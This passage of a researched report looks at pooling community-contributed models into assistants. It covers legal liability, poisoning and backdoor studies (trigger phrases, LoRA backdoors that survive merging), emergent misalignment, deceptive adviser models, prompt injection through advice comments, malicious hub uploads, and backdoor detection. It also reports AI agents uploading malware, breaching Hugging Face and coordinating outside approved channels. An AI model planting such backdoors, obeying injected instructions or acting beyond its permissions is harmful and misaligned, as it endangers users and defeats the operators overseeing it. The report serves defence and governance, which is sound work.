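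The organisers were unusually open about how much they decided themselves. They screened out people who had not recently read about and discussed generative AI, because pilot participants without that background had submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues defend the filter by noting that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT that March, but this also means the filter excluded a large part of the public. Staff reworded statements to make them suitable for training. Anthropic also doubted that the team could have trained the models without close help from the method's developers, which is discouraging for a community working alone. The models were for research, and Anthropic announced no plan to put them in its products.

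The Collective Intelligence Project then tried to make the process available to any group. In its *Community Models*, members propose and vote on principles, and the group-aware rule determines which ones go into a constitution. For each query, a general model checks the constitution, drafts an answer, compares the draft with the principles and revises it. Despite the name, the published method does not train a community model in the sense used here.

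The organisers describe three partner groups. Sri Lankan journalists wanted explanations of technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English, with local examples. Nigerian influencers wanted warnings about misinformation and respect for the country's different cultures and religions. Second Life Project, a community of people returning from long prison terms, wanted answers that put legal counsel ahead of contact with parole officers. Its members knew that therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear, which outside experts would probably have missed.

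All three groups finished their constitutions, but members often did not use the resulting chatbots much. The organisers gave no usage figures. They concluded that a person who wants help with her own task can tell an ordinary chatbot what she needs. They now think shared rules are more useful where nobody can opt out alone, such as in a school district's tutoring system or a court's case-management software. A subfloor also makes most sense in those settings.

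The Collective Intelligence Project's public *Community Model Library* shows why labels need rules. In November 2026, it listed 22 entries, including the three partner groups, the constitution from the 2023 experiment, models based on quotations from the film directors Werner Herzog and David Lynch, one made for a university class, and one called "June Jordan" that offered advice in poetic form. Each entry had a name, a version number and a short description. Only the entry for the 2023 experiment gave a number of participants, and none identified who had approved the result. This is harmless in a library of experiments, but if a general assistant drew on such a pool, users could not tell a community's considered position from a model one person made in an afternoon.

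Denmark has come closest to using separately trained modules for a public purpose. Danish Foundation Models develops open language models for Danish, and its partners include the University of Southern Denmark and the company Ordbogen. Hospitals, universities and public bodies hold Danish texts that they cannot legally share, so the project wants each to train its own module, and it would then combine the modules. *Modular LLMs at scale* (July 2026), from the institute Ai2, reports that the project started from FlexOlmo, which Ai2 created. Ai2 had no part in the Danish work.

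The project's published result so far is FlexMoRE, the compressed version of FlexOlmo. Pirchert and colleagues built it from FlexOlmo's modules, whose owners were only simulated, so it does not show that a Danish hospital has trained a module, agreed terms with other owners or withdrawn. The project aims to let users download only the languages and subjects they need and run the model on their own machines, which would bypass the big assistants rather than plug into them.

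None of these projects put a model contributed by a community into a widely used general assistant. People use Te Hiku's tools, but in Te Hiku's own apps.

### The rules a pool would need

An operator who wanted to do this properly would need terms that still hold when people disagree. The following minimum rules are based on the problems above.

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Admission | A named body submits the model and explains its authority to do so. Members test it before it joins. |
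| Documentation | The record lists the texts, the starting model, who took part, where they disagreed and who declined. |
| Updates | Approval covers one version of the community model with one version of the assistant. If either changes, members test again. |
| Appeals | Members can challenge an answer or a label, and somebody independent of the operator decides by a deadline. |
| Removal | The community can withdraw without giving a reason. The operator must also delete copies and stop using stored comments. |
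| Liability | A contract states who answers to users, to members and to regulators. |

Members need to do the testing because outsiders, such as auditors who do not know the language, can miss problems. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawai'i, gives the example of models that mistranslate traditional stories or leave out the ʻokina, a letter of the Hawaiian alphabet. Operators also need their own security checks and should be able to suspend a dangerous model immediately, provided the community can appeal afterwards.

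*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) contains a detailed appeals procedure for group discussions that would adapt well. Participants can flag any clause of a summary that misrepresents them, with an explanation of up to 100 words, and the system offers two or three other wordings. Each person gets three challenges per round, to prevent flooding. Members of an under-represented group get

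3 + 2 × (1 − p),

where p is the group's share of participants. With 100 participants and a minority of ten, each minority member gets 4.8 challenges on average. The minority has 48 in all and the other 90 people have 270. The bonus is therefore modest, and it would matter more who rules on the challenges than how many each side may file.

A community's contribution is easy to remove if it is written advice but harder to remove if its weights have been merged with the assistant's. A community that may want to leave should therefore settle which design will be used before it contributes.

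### Who is legally responsible in the EU?

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model, inform the businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

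A community that fine-tunes somebody else's model does not usually become a provider under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that it becomes one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and even then its duties cover only the modification. This interpretation comes from Commission guidelines first published in July 2025 and is not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

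The threshold is far above what most communities could reach. Training computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. A community that tunes a model on ten million tokens, after the developer trained it on a trillion, adds about 0.001%. In FlexOlmo, each owner trained on 50 billion tokens and the public model on a trillion, so one owner's share is about 5%, ignoring the extra networks. But seven owners together reach 35%. Whoever combined their modules could therefore cross the line if regulators counted the training together. (FlexOlmo's public model took about 4 × 10²² operations, below the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a sign of a general-purpose model, so it might fall outside these rules altogether.)

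According to the law firm Freshfields, when several organisations develop a model together, the provider is typically the coordinator, though it can be the consortium itself. A federation that runs a subfloor should therefore expect to be the provider. Fine-tuning by the original provider or on its behalf never creates a new model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. So if an assistant's owner hires a community to train an adapter, the owner remains the provider, but a community that trains the same adapter independently counts as a modifier. In a pool that uses only written advice, nobody modifies the assistant, so the one-third rule doesn't apply. The operator still has to follow the Act's separate rules for AI systems.

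The Act exempts providers from much of the required documentation if they release their model under a licence that allows anyone to use, change and distribute it, and if the model poses no systemic risk. A licence like Te Hiku's, which forbids certain uses, would not qualify. Few communities will ever be providers, but any that are would have to choose between keeping control of their model and having less paperwork.

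These duties do not settle who should compensate a user who follows bad advice. Suresh and colleagues compare the relationship to the one between an app store and its developers, in which the store sets conditions and removes apps that break them, but they consider it unresolved who is responsible for the resulting harm. In a pool, the operator admits the models, decides when to consult them and usually earns the money, so it is the natural party to be liable to users. A small charity could not pay large damages and would be unwise to contribute a model if it had to. The contract could limit the charity's liability to problems it knew about and concealed, such as a hidden change to the model or false claims about whom the charity represents.

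## How much harm can one bad contribution do, and can it be screened out?

Operators would rather prevent a contributed model from doing harm than rely on a contract to settle who pays for it. The damage one bad model can do depends heavily on how the system combines its models.

The broadest test so far is *Among Us* (2026), by Yang, Ding and colleagues. They started with five sound models, all versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on different material, such as maths, Python code and general conversation. They then added a sixth that tended to give wrong, misleading or unsafe answers. They made each bad model through hostile instructions, steering (altering the model's internal state while it runs), fine-tuning on bad answers, or reinforcement learning with reversed rewards.

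The researchers tried eight ways of combining the models, two at each of four levels (API, text, logit and weight). They tested them on ten datasets covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and following instructions. In the table, the safety test is CocoNot, which checks whether a model declines requests it should not fulfil, such as one for help tapping a neighbour's phone. Each cell shows the score without a bad model, then the lowest score with one.

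| Method | Average of ten tests | Safety | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router (language model) | 61% → 49% | 56.8% → 36.8% | 57.6% → 42.0% |
| Router (graph network) | 54% → 36% | 61.3% → 16.8% | 73.8% → 26.0% |
| Debate | 58% → 54% | 29.8% → 20.0% | 65.3% → 61.1% |
| Feedback | 46% → 43% | 29.6% → 14.8% | 66.7% → 38.3% |
| Averaged logits | 49% → 50% | 49.9% → 45.4% | 59.6% → 61.3% |
| Contrasted logits | 44% → 41% | 51.9% → 52.1% | 56.5% → 22.0% |
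| Greedy merging | 55% → 55% | 44.4% → 43.0% | 53.5% → 53.0% |
| DARE-TIES merging | 61% → 58% | 54.9% → 52.9% | 49.5% → 52.3% |

The averages are plain means of the ten scores. The paper reports slightly different average losses, such as 35.0% instead of 33% for the graph router.

The routers' scores fell the most. Debate and feedback lost only 6–7% on average, but the safety score for feedback halved. Both also started with lower safety scores, below 30% even without a bad model, while the original Qwen model scored 53.1% by itself. The language-model router was still safer with a bad model than debate was without one.

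Averaged logits and greedy merging showed no average loss, but the comparison somewhat favours them. The researchers tested the routers and text methods with all four kinds of bad model, but tested the other methods with only the two trained kinds. This left out steering, which did the most damage to routers. With only the two trained kinds, the routers still lost 9–14% on average.

### Why a router is more exposed than an average

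A router hands the whole answer to one model. If it sends a share r of the questions to a bad model that scores b, and the other answers score g, the system scores

(1 − r) · g + r · b.

The steered model scored 0.3% on the safety test by itself. If the other answers stayed as good as before, the graph router must have sent that model about 73% of the questions for its score to fall from 61.3% to 16.8%. Sending it an equal share, one sixth, would have left the score near 51%, so the router apparently sent a disproportionate share of questions to the worst model in the pool.

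Averaging the models' scores limits the harm one bad model can do. Suppose five sound models each score a safe word 2 points above an unsafe one, and a bad model scores the unsafe word 4 points higher. The average favours the safe word by (5 × 2 − 4)/6 = 1 point, so the safe word's probability falls only from 88% to 73%. If a router had picked only the bad model, that probability would be 2%.

But logits have no upper limit. If the bad model favoured the unsafe word by 16 points, the safe word's probability would drop to 27%. Averaging the models' probabilities instead would prevent this, because one model in six could then change a word's probability by at most 17 percentage points.

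Working at a deeper level does not by itself protect a system. The maths score of the contrasted logits method fell from 56.5% to 22.0%. The method takes 1.2 times the scores of the best-ranked model and subtracts 0.2 times those of the worst, so one model again has most of the influence.

Greedy merging is safe for a different reason. It adds a model only if that improves results on trial questions, so it rarely includes a harmful one. DARE-TIES has no such check, and its score on one set of reasoning problems fell from 51.8% to 14.5%. But greedy merging would also leave out a sincere community model unless the trial questions covered something that community knows or values.

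In *Modular Pluralism*, the averaging mode limits each community's influence on the answer to its weight. The steering mode is closer to a router, because the assistant bases its whole answer on one community's comment. The assistant still writes that answer, so it can refuse to repeat something dangerous, but it may not notice a plausible falsehood.

### How persuasive is one bad adviser?

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a system in which three models answer, three more revise the answers, and a seventh writes the final version. When they instructed one of the revising models to argue for wrong conclusions, the system's win rate on AlpacaEval, a comparison of chatbot answers, fell from 49.2% to 37.9%. The seventh model had scored 38.1% alone, so one deceptive model cancelled the entire benefit of adding the other five.

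The damage was worse in a reading test where each adviser saw only part of a story and the final model saw none of it. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3%. This setup is closer to a pool of community models, since each community may know things that neither the assistant nor the other communities can check. When every adviser had the whole story and a different model wrote the answer, one deceptive adviser lowered accuracy only from 97.4% to 87.8%.

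In the reading test with complete stories, a stronger assistant lost less accuracy. A Llama model with 8 billion weights fell from 98.2% to 71.8%, while one with 405 billion fell from 99.0% to 91.8%. On AlpacaEval, though, the loss was about the same whatever the size of the final model, and a larger deceptive model did more damage. All of these models date from 2024.

The number of malicious models also matters. With five in the pool, Yang and colleagues found that scores fell by 88.0% on the safety test, 58.9% in maths and 51.5% on a test of common misconceptions. Malicious models of the same kind did more harm than a varied set. Limiting near-copies, which protects the fairness of a vote, would therefore also improve security.

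### What the defences caught

*Among Us* tested two kinds of defence, one without an outside judge and one with. In the first, the models in a debate or feedback system began by voting on which of them looked suspicious and excluded those. A router instead either picked at random between the two top-ranked models or switched to the runner-up when its confidence was low. In the second, a language model or a reward model (a scoring model used in post-training) judged every model's first answers and disabled the lowest scorers.

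On average, the defended systems scored about 95% of what they had scored before the attack. Outside judges did somewhat better than the models' own defences. Scores on the safety test recovered to only 89% on average, with a worst case near 75%.

These percentages are the defended score divided by the original score, so a system that lost little counts as almost fully recovered even without a defence. In the worst case, a steered model lowered the language-model router's safety score from 56.8% to 41.0%, and choosing randomly between two models raised it only to 42.4%. The defended score was 75% of the original, although the defence recovered only 9% of the lost points.

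Some defences made the results worse. When the pool included the model trained on inverted rewards, feedback scored 25.4% for safety without a defence and 23–24% with any of them. One defence, picking at random between the two best-ranked models, lowered the language-model router's coding score under attack from 83.6% to 72.1%.

The attackers were also easy to catch. The steered model solved no school maths problems on its own, so any test before admission would have exposed it. The reward model used as a judge appears to be the same one the researchers had inverted to train an attacker. If so, that attacker was trained to produce exactly the kind of answers the judge scores low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may be more sophisticated and may adapt, and they tested defences only for routing and text exchange. A patient attacker would submit a model that answers well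 except on the subject the attacker wants to influence, or one that misbehaves only when a hidden trigger appears.

### Slant is harder to measure than failure

*Among Us* lists models that push a political agenda as a threat, but none of its ten datasets measures political or cultural slant. For a pool of community models, this gap matters more than the maths scores, because a group that wants to sway an assistant's answers on immigration has no reason to submit a model that fails at arithmetic.

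Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, tested slant directly by having 50 copies of a small Llama model discuss four topics for ten rounds. Each copy had an opinion score between −2 and +2. In every round, it received the other copies' opinions and reasons and could change its own score by one step. The researchers fixed up to ten copies at +2 and started the rest between −1 and +1.

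The fixed minority had a large effect. On AI regulation, the other copies moved by an average of 0.02 points with no fixed minority, 0.25 with two fixed copies and 1.49 with ten. But on vaccine mandates, immigration and climate change, the copies moved 0.66 to 0.78 points towards +2 even without a fixed minority, and on climate change, two fixed copies did not increase this drift. The fixed copies were pushing the others in a direction they already tended to move, and the researchers did not test a minority fixed at −2.

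The setting also exaggerates what would happen in a pool, because these copies read the same extreme view for ten rounds, while the assistant in *Modular Pluralism* reads each comment once. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a slanted minority will be outvoted. The neutral copies' wording also became more like the minority's, sometimes even when their stated opinions had moved only moderately.

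### When the outlier is honest

The most effective defence in the reading test worked mostly by discarding minority answers, which shows why security and representation conflict. Wolf and colleagues converted the advisers' answers into vectors, sorted them into two clusters by similarity and threw away the smaller cluster. Accuracy rose from 44% to 82%. When they kept all the answers and only told the final model which cluster each belonged to, accuracy reached 55%.

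Removing outlying answers makes sense when a question has one right answer and most contributors are honest, but on a question of values it excludes whoever disagrees with the majority. Suppose five models estimate the probability that an autopsy is acceptable at between 0.50 and 0.60, and a religious minority's model estimates it at 0.05. An attacker who wants to lower the result submits a model that gives 0.40. A filter that removes the most distant answer will reject the minority's sincere answer and keep the attacker's.

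Engineers have known about this problem for years from federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each organisation sends its weight changes to a central server, which combines them. A survey, *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), notes that filters based on distance assume that honest participants have similar data. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) says that such filtering "may inadvertently discard minority perspectives".

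In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured how rules designed to resist outliers affect participants' influence, using simulated collaborations based on real data from four to six hospitals or regions. These groups are about the size of the pool in *Modular Pluralism*, though the models were simple medical classifiers, not language models. The rules gave less influence to whichever participant was least typical. In the heart-disease group, that was Switzerland, which had only 30 patients in the training data and got about half of an equal share of influence when the rule took the median of the participants' changes. In a group that classified skin images, the least typical participant was the largest centre, which also got about half of an equal share.

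One simulated attacker kept its changes within the normal spread of the honest hospitals' changes. The attack hardly affected the worst-served honest hospital when the changes were combined with a plain average, but it lowered that hospital's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points when the median was used as a defence.

Malkani also separated the damage an attacker does from the loss of its honest data. When the largest heart hospital turned malicious, accuracy under the median fell by about 19 points, and almost all of that drop came from losing the hospital's honest data. An operator who wrongly expels an honest participant loses the same accuracy. The expelled participant may lose more, since one hospital's accuracy on its own patients was 34.4 points lower when it stayed out.

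### Can an outside judge be neutral?

An outside judge applies its own standard of a good answer, so it may be no fairer to minorities than a method that compares the models with one another. With no demographic profile in the prompt, the post-trained models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested scored 0.047 lower on average for similarity to Black raters than to White raters, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a profile moved the models even further from Black raters.

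Reward models have a different slant. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven of them with American survey answers. The models agreed most with people from the South and people with less formal education, and least with some religious groups and people with more extreme politics. Overall agreement depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups was fairly similar across all seven, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. A defence that disables the lowest scorer depends on this order, so replacing one reward model with another may not help the groups at the bottom. Prompts did not correct the bias either.

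A judge may also penalise how a community writes. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), which examines reward models' bias against African American Language, points out that outsiders know little about who rated the answers in most of the training data. A model trained on a community's own speech could score badly even when the judge does not penalise its views.

Automatic screens are therefore better for flagging community models for human review than for deciding which ones to remove. An operator could run a sample of questions with and without each model and see which answers change. A large change might mean an attack, or that the model is supplying a view the assistant lacked. Members of the affected community are best placed to tell which.

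### Dissent, error and malice

Factual errors, malicious models and sincere dissent can all be equally far from the majority view, but other evidence can distinguish them. A factual error conflicts with a source that the contributor would usually accept. A malicious model misrepresents its community or has a hidden purpose. Sincere dissent passes both checks because the community's members recognise the view as theirs and disagree with the majority about what matters, rather than about facts.

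| Contribution | Do members recognise it? | Are its facts right? | Does it urge harm to others? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A church's model that opposes most autopsies | Yes | Yes | No | Admit it, however unusual the view |
| A patient group's model that gives an outdated drug dose | Yes | No | Not deliberately | Return it for correction |
| A model that opponents built to discredit the church | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Reject it |
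| A model of a movement that wants a minority expelled | Yes | Often not | Yes | Refuse it a place |

Real comments rarely fit just one row of the table. For example, "Vaccines cause infertility, and parents should decide" combines a false claim with a value that many people hold. The operator should correct the claim and keep the value, which is possible with written advice but not with merged weights. Facts can also be hard to check when a community passes on its knowledge orally, so a claim should not be treated as an error just because it has no written source.

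Recognition by members is also an imperfect test. Attackers could pose as members, and members who dislike a dissenting group within their community could report its model as fake. The test works best where a recognised body can confirm who belongs to the community.

The movement in the last row is the hardest case, because its model may accurately represent what its members believe. *Modular Pluralism* warns that "hateful fringe communities" may seek better representation and asks operators to make sure that nobody has engineered a model for malicious purposes. That rule excludes the fake church model, but it may not exclude an accurate model of a hateful group's beliefs.

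Such a model could be useful to moderators and researchers, who need to know how the movement argues and could be misled by a sanitised summary. An operator with the power to exclude "hateful" groups may apply the word to religious or political opponents. But adding the model to the pool also lets the group help write answers for everyone, including the people it wants expelled.

Giving the group a tiny weight does not solve this. With a weight of 1%, its model could move an averaged survey result by at most one percentage point. But in a summary, its comment would take up as much room as anyone else's, and a user who asked for the group's perspective would get an answer based entirely on that comment.

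The operator would do better to refuse the group a place and let the assistant describe its beliefs from outside sources. It should base the refusal on a published rule about what the model's answers would do to other people, and apply the same rule to the majority's models. A conservative religious community could then explain why its own members may not enter same-sex marriages. If its model advised a landlord to turn away a gay couple, the operator would block that answer, and the community could appeal to someone independent.

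## What can be hidden inside a contributed model or its training data?

The malicious models in *Among Us* misbehaved openly, so ordinary tests could catch them. A contribution can also pass every test and do harm later because something went wrong while people were collecting its training texts, training it, uploading it or combining it with other models.

Suppose a society that promotes a dialect with few speakers gathers 6,000 texts from its members and a public forum. It trains an adapter on them and uploads it to a hub, a site where people share models. An operator downloads the adapter and connects it to an assistant. The society is honest, but each of these steps has a weak point.

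### Planted texts

Anyone who can post on the forum can write part of the training data. *Poisoning* means planting harmful examples there, often to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a hidden behavior in a model. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data to teach it to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough for any model, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean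 text as the smallest.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. In fact, 250 documents were enough, and they made up 0.00016% of the model's training tokens.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally.

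250 posts would not necessarily corrupt the society's adapter. That number comes from tests that made models trained from scratch produce gibberish. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and the study did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. The fine-tuning tests used instructions with answers, not a few thousand forum posts, and did not try to change a model's opinions. A 2023 study by Wan and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues cite, came closer to that. As few as 100 poisoned examples made an older model treat chosen words as negative.

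Openly collected community texts are particularly exposed to tampering, because attackers can read the public call for contributions and learn where to post. If little writing exists in a dialect, one person can supply a noticeable share of it, and few outsiders can read the dialect well enough to spot a problem.

The collection's small size helps the defence, though. If 250 of the 6,000 texts are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If 25 are enough for the attack, the chance drops to 34%. Reading 100 documents of the length used in the study would take about a day. Readers would recognise gibberish immediately, but they could easily miss a fluent post with a false claim about a rival group.

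### How honest training can go wrong

The society could also cause harm without any attacker. If one busy section of the forum consists of reckless investment tips, the adapter will probably learn to give such tips, and it may also start giving harmful answers on subjects unrelated to money. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for broad misbehavior caused by narrow training on bad examples.

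*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Pushing the model's internal state towards honesty while it answered raised the honesty score to at least 74.6%, but 21–24% of answers were still misaligned.

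Using a small adapter does not prevent the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports it across model families and sizes, even with adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible. Researchers still disagree about why it spreads so far. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varies across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict which questions would be worst affected. The damage therefore depends on the starting model as well as the community's texts.

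Preventing misalignment during training looks more promising than repairing it afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes blocking certain directions in the model's internal state throughout fine-tuning. This reduced the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. A small community would have great difficulty finding these directions itself, so the operator or the original developer would have to supply them.

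These experiments used narrow sets of bad examples. A forum contains bad advice mixed with many other kinds of text, and it is unclear how much bad advice it can contain before the effect appears. An operator should therefore test a community model on subjects far from those in its training texts and compare the results with those of the starting model.

### Backdoors in adapters

An attacker who trains an adapter has more control than one who plants texts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, hid a bias against Joe Biden in a coding adapter for Llama 2 7B. On questions about him, the average positivity score fell from 73 out of 100 with a clean adapter to 30 with the altered one, but the adapter's coding score did not fall. The poisoned examples amounted to only 1–2% of the adapter's ordinary training data.

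This trigger is a familiar name, so anyone who asks about Biden could notice the slant, but a tester who only checks code would not.

Many of the same researchers then studied whether backdoors survive merging. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) merged backdoored adapters with adapters that add a useful skill and measured how often a trigger still produced the hidden behaviour, such as an insult or a refusal to help. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B.

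| Skill | Skill score, clean adapter | Plain merging: skill / backdoor success | Merging designed for the attack: skill / backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 87.5 | 85.9 / 55.3% | 84.8 / 95.8% |
| Medical questions | 65.0 | 60.2 / 84.8% | 62.7 / 98.0% |
| Coding | 43.7 | 18.6 / 96.4% | 34.9 / 99.6% |

A user might notice the drop in coding but probably not the one of two or three points in the other skills. One possible defence, which merges adapters to make a model less toxic, did not stop the attack.

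In these tests, the attacker merged the adapters before uploading the result. An operator who averages adapters from six communities would dilute each one further, so the figures may overstate the risk in that case.

Some attacks work only after the operator merges the contributed model with others. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, called SMOKE, and tests several defences. Fine-tuning the merged model brought the attack's success rate below 25%. Pruning, which removes some of the weights, and a method called CROW helped with two kinds of merging, but with a third, TIES, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Fine-tuning the contributed model before merging could backfire by exposing the backdoor early, and merging then carried it into the combined model.

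*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes a related attack, in which models that are safe separately become unsafe when merged. The operator therefore has to test the combined model as well as each contribution, and repeat the test whenever the pool changes. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) propose a less demanding option, a lightweight defence for merged models that they say works even against unknown backdoors.

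Other ways of combining models can pass on a backdoor too. Proxy-tuning applies the changes from fine-tuning the contributed model to the assistant's scores, and those changes would presumably include hidden behaviour. If the contributed model instead gives written advice, a trigger can change only that advice, which a person can read afterwards.

### What attackers have actually uploaded

The documented attacks on model hubs have mostly been ordinary malware. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of an OpenAI model at the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, a large public hub. According to its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the copy showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, almost certainly an inflated number. The malicious code was in a script rather than in the model's weights. Users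 who followed the instructions in the description ran the script, which installed a program that stole passwords.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. One uploader had hidden a program for controlling Windows computers in the unread space at the end of two model files. Days later, the uploader changed the models' templates, which are small programs that format each conversation before the model reads it. With the new templates, the models would ask users to run a command that started the hidden program. Checks at upload could not have found the harmful templates because the uploader added them later. Dobler (2026), in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*,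 reports that Hugging Face has since blocked all five models.

The same week, an AI agent uploaded a credential-stealing program disguised as a tuned Llama model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that a second upload from the same account contained no weights at all and drew no warning from the hub. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day, and the security firm JFrog found no sign of real victims. Underhill's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (2026) reports that an AI agent breached the hub's own production systems in July 2026.

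Registries of assistant add-ons, or *skills*, have had more trouble with malicious uploads. A skill is mainly a page of written instructions for the assistant, sometimes with code. In February 2026, researchers checked all 2,857 skills on the ClawHub registry and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from one campaign, according to SC Media.

Larger searches found lower rates. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills out of 98,380, and the platforms removed all of them after the researchers reported them. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 out of about 150,000, including 262 in three registries that already had security checks. These are minimum figures, since each search confirmed only what its method could detect.

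None of these uploads was a model trained to misrepresent a community. The attackers mostly wanted passwords and control of computers, although they used the same channels a community would use. The model scan checked for hidden files and harmful templates, so it could not have detected a political slant in the weights. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that such models don't exist.

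Skills most closely resemble a community model that writes advice, because in both cases the assistant reads a stranger's text and acts on it. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills and found mostly familiar kinds of attack, but a few skills rewrote the assistant's identity and goals.

### Advice that gives orders

A community model's comment goes into the same prompt as the operator's instructions, and an assistant can't always tell the two apart. An instruction in a comment could make the assistant ignore the other communities, recommend a particular organisation, or, if it has the access, send email or open files. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. It may happen without the community's knowledge, because if its model looks up recent forum posts before writing, an outsider's post can pass an instruction through the model to the assistant.

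Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill from the assistant's permissions, so a malicious skill can act through the assistant's accounts. A pool can avoid this if the software labels each comment as quoted material and the assistant reads the comments in a step where it has no access to files, email or other tools.

Training may also help. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, the company planned to teach its models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels.

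An operator could also screen comments before the assistant reads them. *SkillScreen* (2026) does this for skills by scoring their written instructions and sending those with high scores to a human reviewer. It can't detect harm that exists only in the accompanying code. This matters less for plain written comments, which contain no code, but a screen for commands will not detect a persuasive falsehood.

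### Can anyone find a backdoor without the trigger?

Testing a model's answers reveals a backdoor only if a question contains the trigger or something close to it. If the trigger appears in one ordinary question out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 questions has about a 10% chance of including it, and a test of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. If the trigger is a secret phrase, it might never come up by chance.

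Some researchers therefore examine the weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) measured features such as how concentrated an adapter's changes are in a single direction. For each of three small starting models, they trained a detector on 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones. Each detector then classified all 100 new adapters correctly. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports separating clean adapters from backdoored ones perfectly, using simple measures of how large the weight changes are.

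*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, November 2026) reached a very different result. The study gave a language model a one-page summary of how training had changed a small coding model's weights. Some of the coding models had a backdoor that made the code they generated contact the wrong web address. The language model detected the backdoor in 40 of 47 fully fine-tuned models and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, but it detected none of the 48 backdoored adapters. One likely reason for the difference is that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained their detectors on backdoors made in the same way as those in the test, while Bulut's language model had no such examples.

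A comparison that needed little computation worked much better for adapters. Software ran the original and tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that tuning had made more likely. With this list, the reviewer caught 41 of the 48. The backdoor apparently changed the word probabilities even without its trigger. Neither study tested an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to evade it.

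Bulut's reviewer also relies on a short statement of what the training was meant to change. When the statement allowed the new web address, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 models. A software supplier can easily write such a statement, but a community model is meant to change answers on many subjects, so a planted slant could pass as one of the intended changes.

The scan also raises false alarms. If 10 out of 1,000 contributions contain a backdoor and the scan performs as it did on the fully fine-tuned models, it would flag about nine of the ten, along with about 22 clean contributions. People would still have to review each flag.

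### What protection would cost a small community

File formats are the easiest problem to fix. In 2025, researchers found models on Hugging Face that gave attackers remote access to users' computers, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. The files misused pickle, a format that can run code when software loads a file. The safer *safetensors* format stores the weights without code. Its loader also rejects files with unexplained extra data, which would have blocked the programs that Düzgün found at the end of model files. But templates and scripts can sit in separate files, so they need their own check.

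A digital signature proves who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. It would help an operator reject the fake OpenAI model, and a signature covering the template would have revealed the later change. But a poisoned adapter from the honest dialect society would still have a valid signature.

| Protection | What it can catch or limit | What it misses | Cost to the community |
|---|---|---|---|
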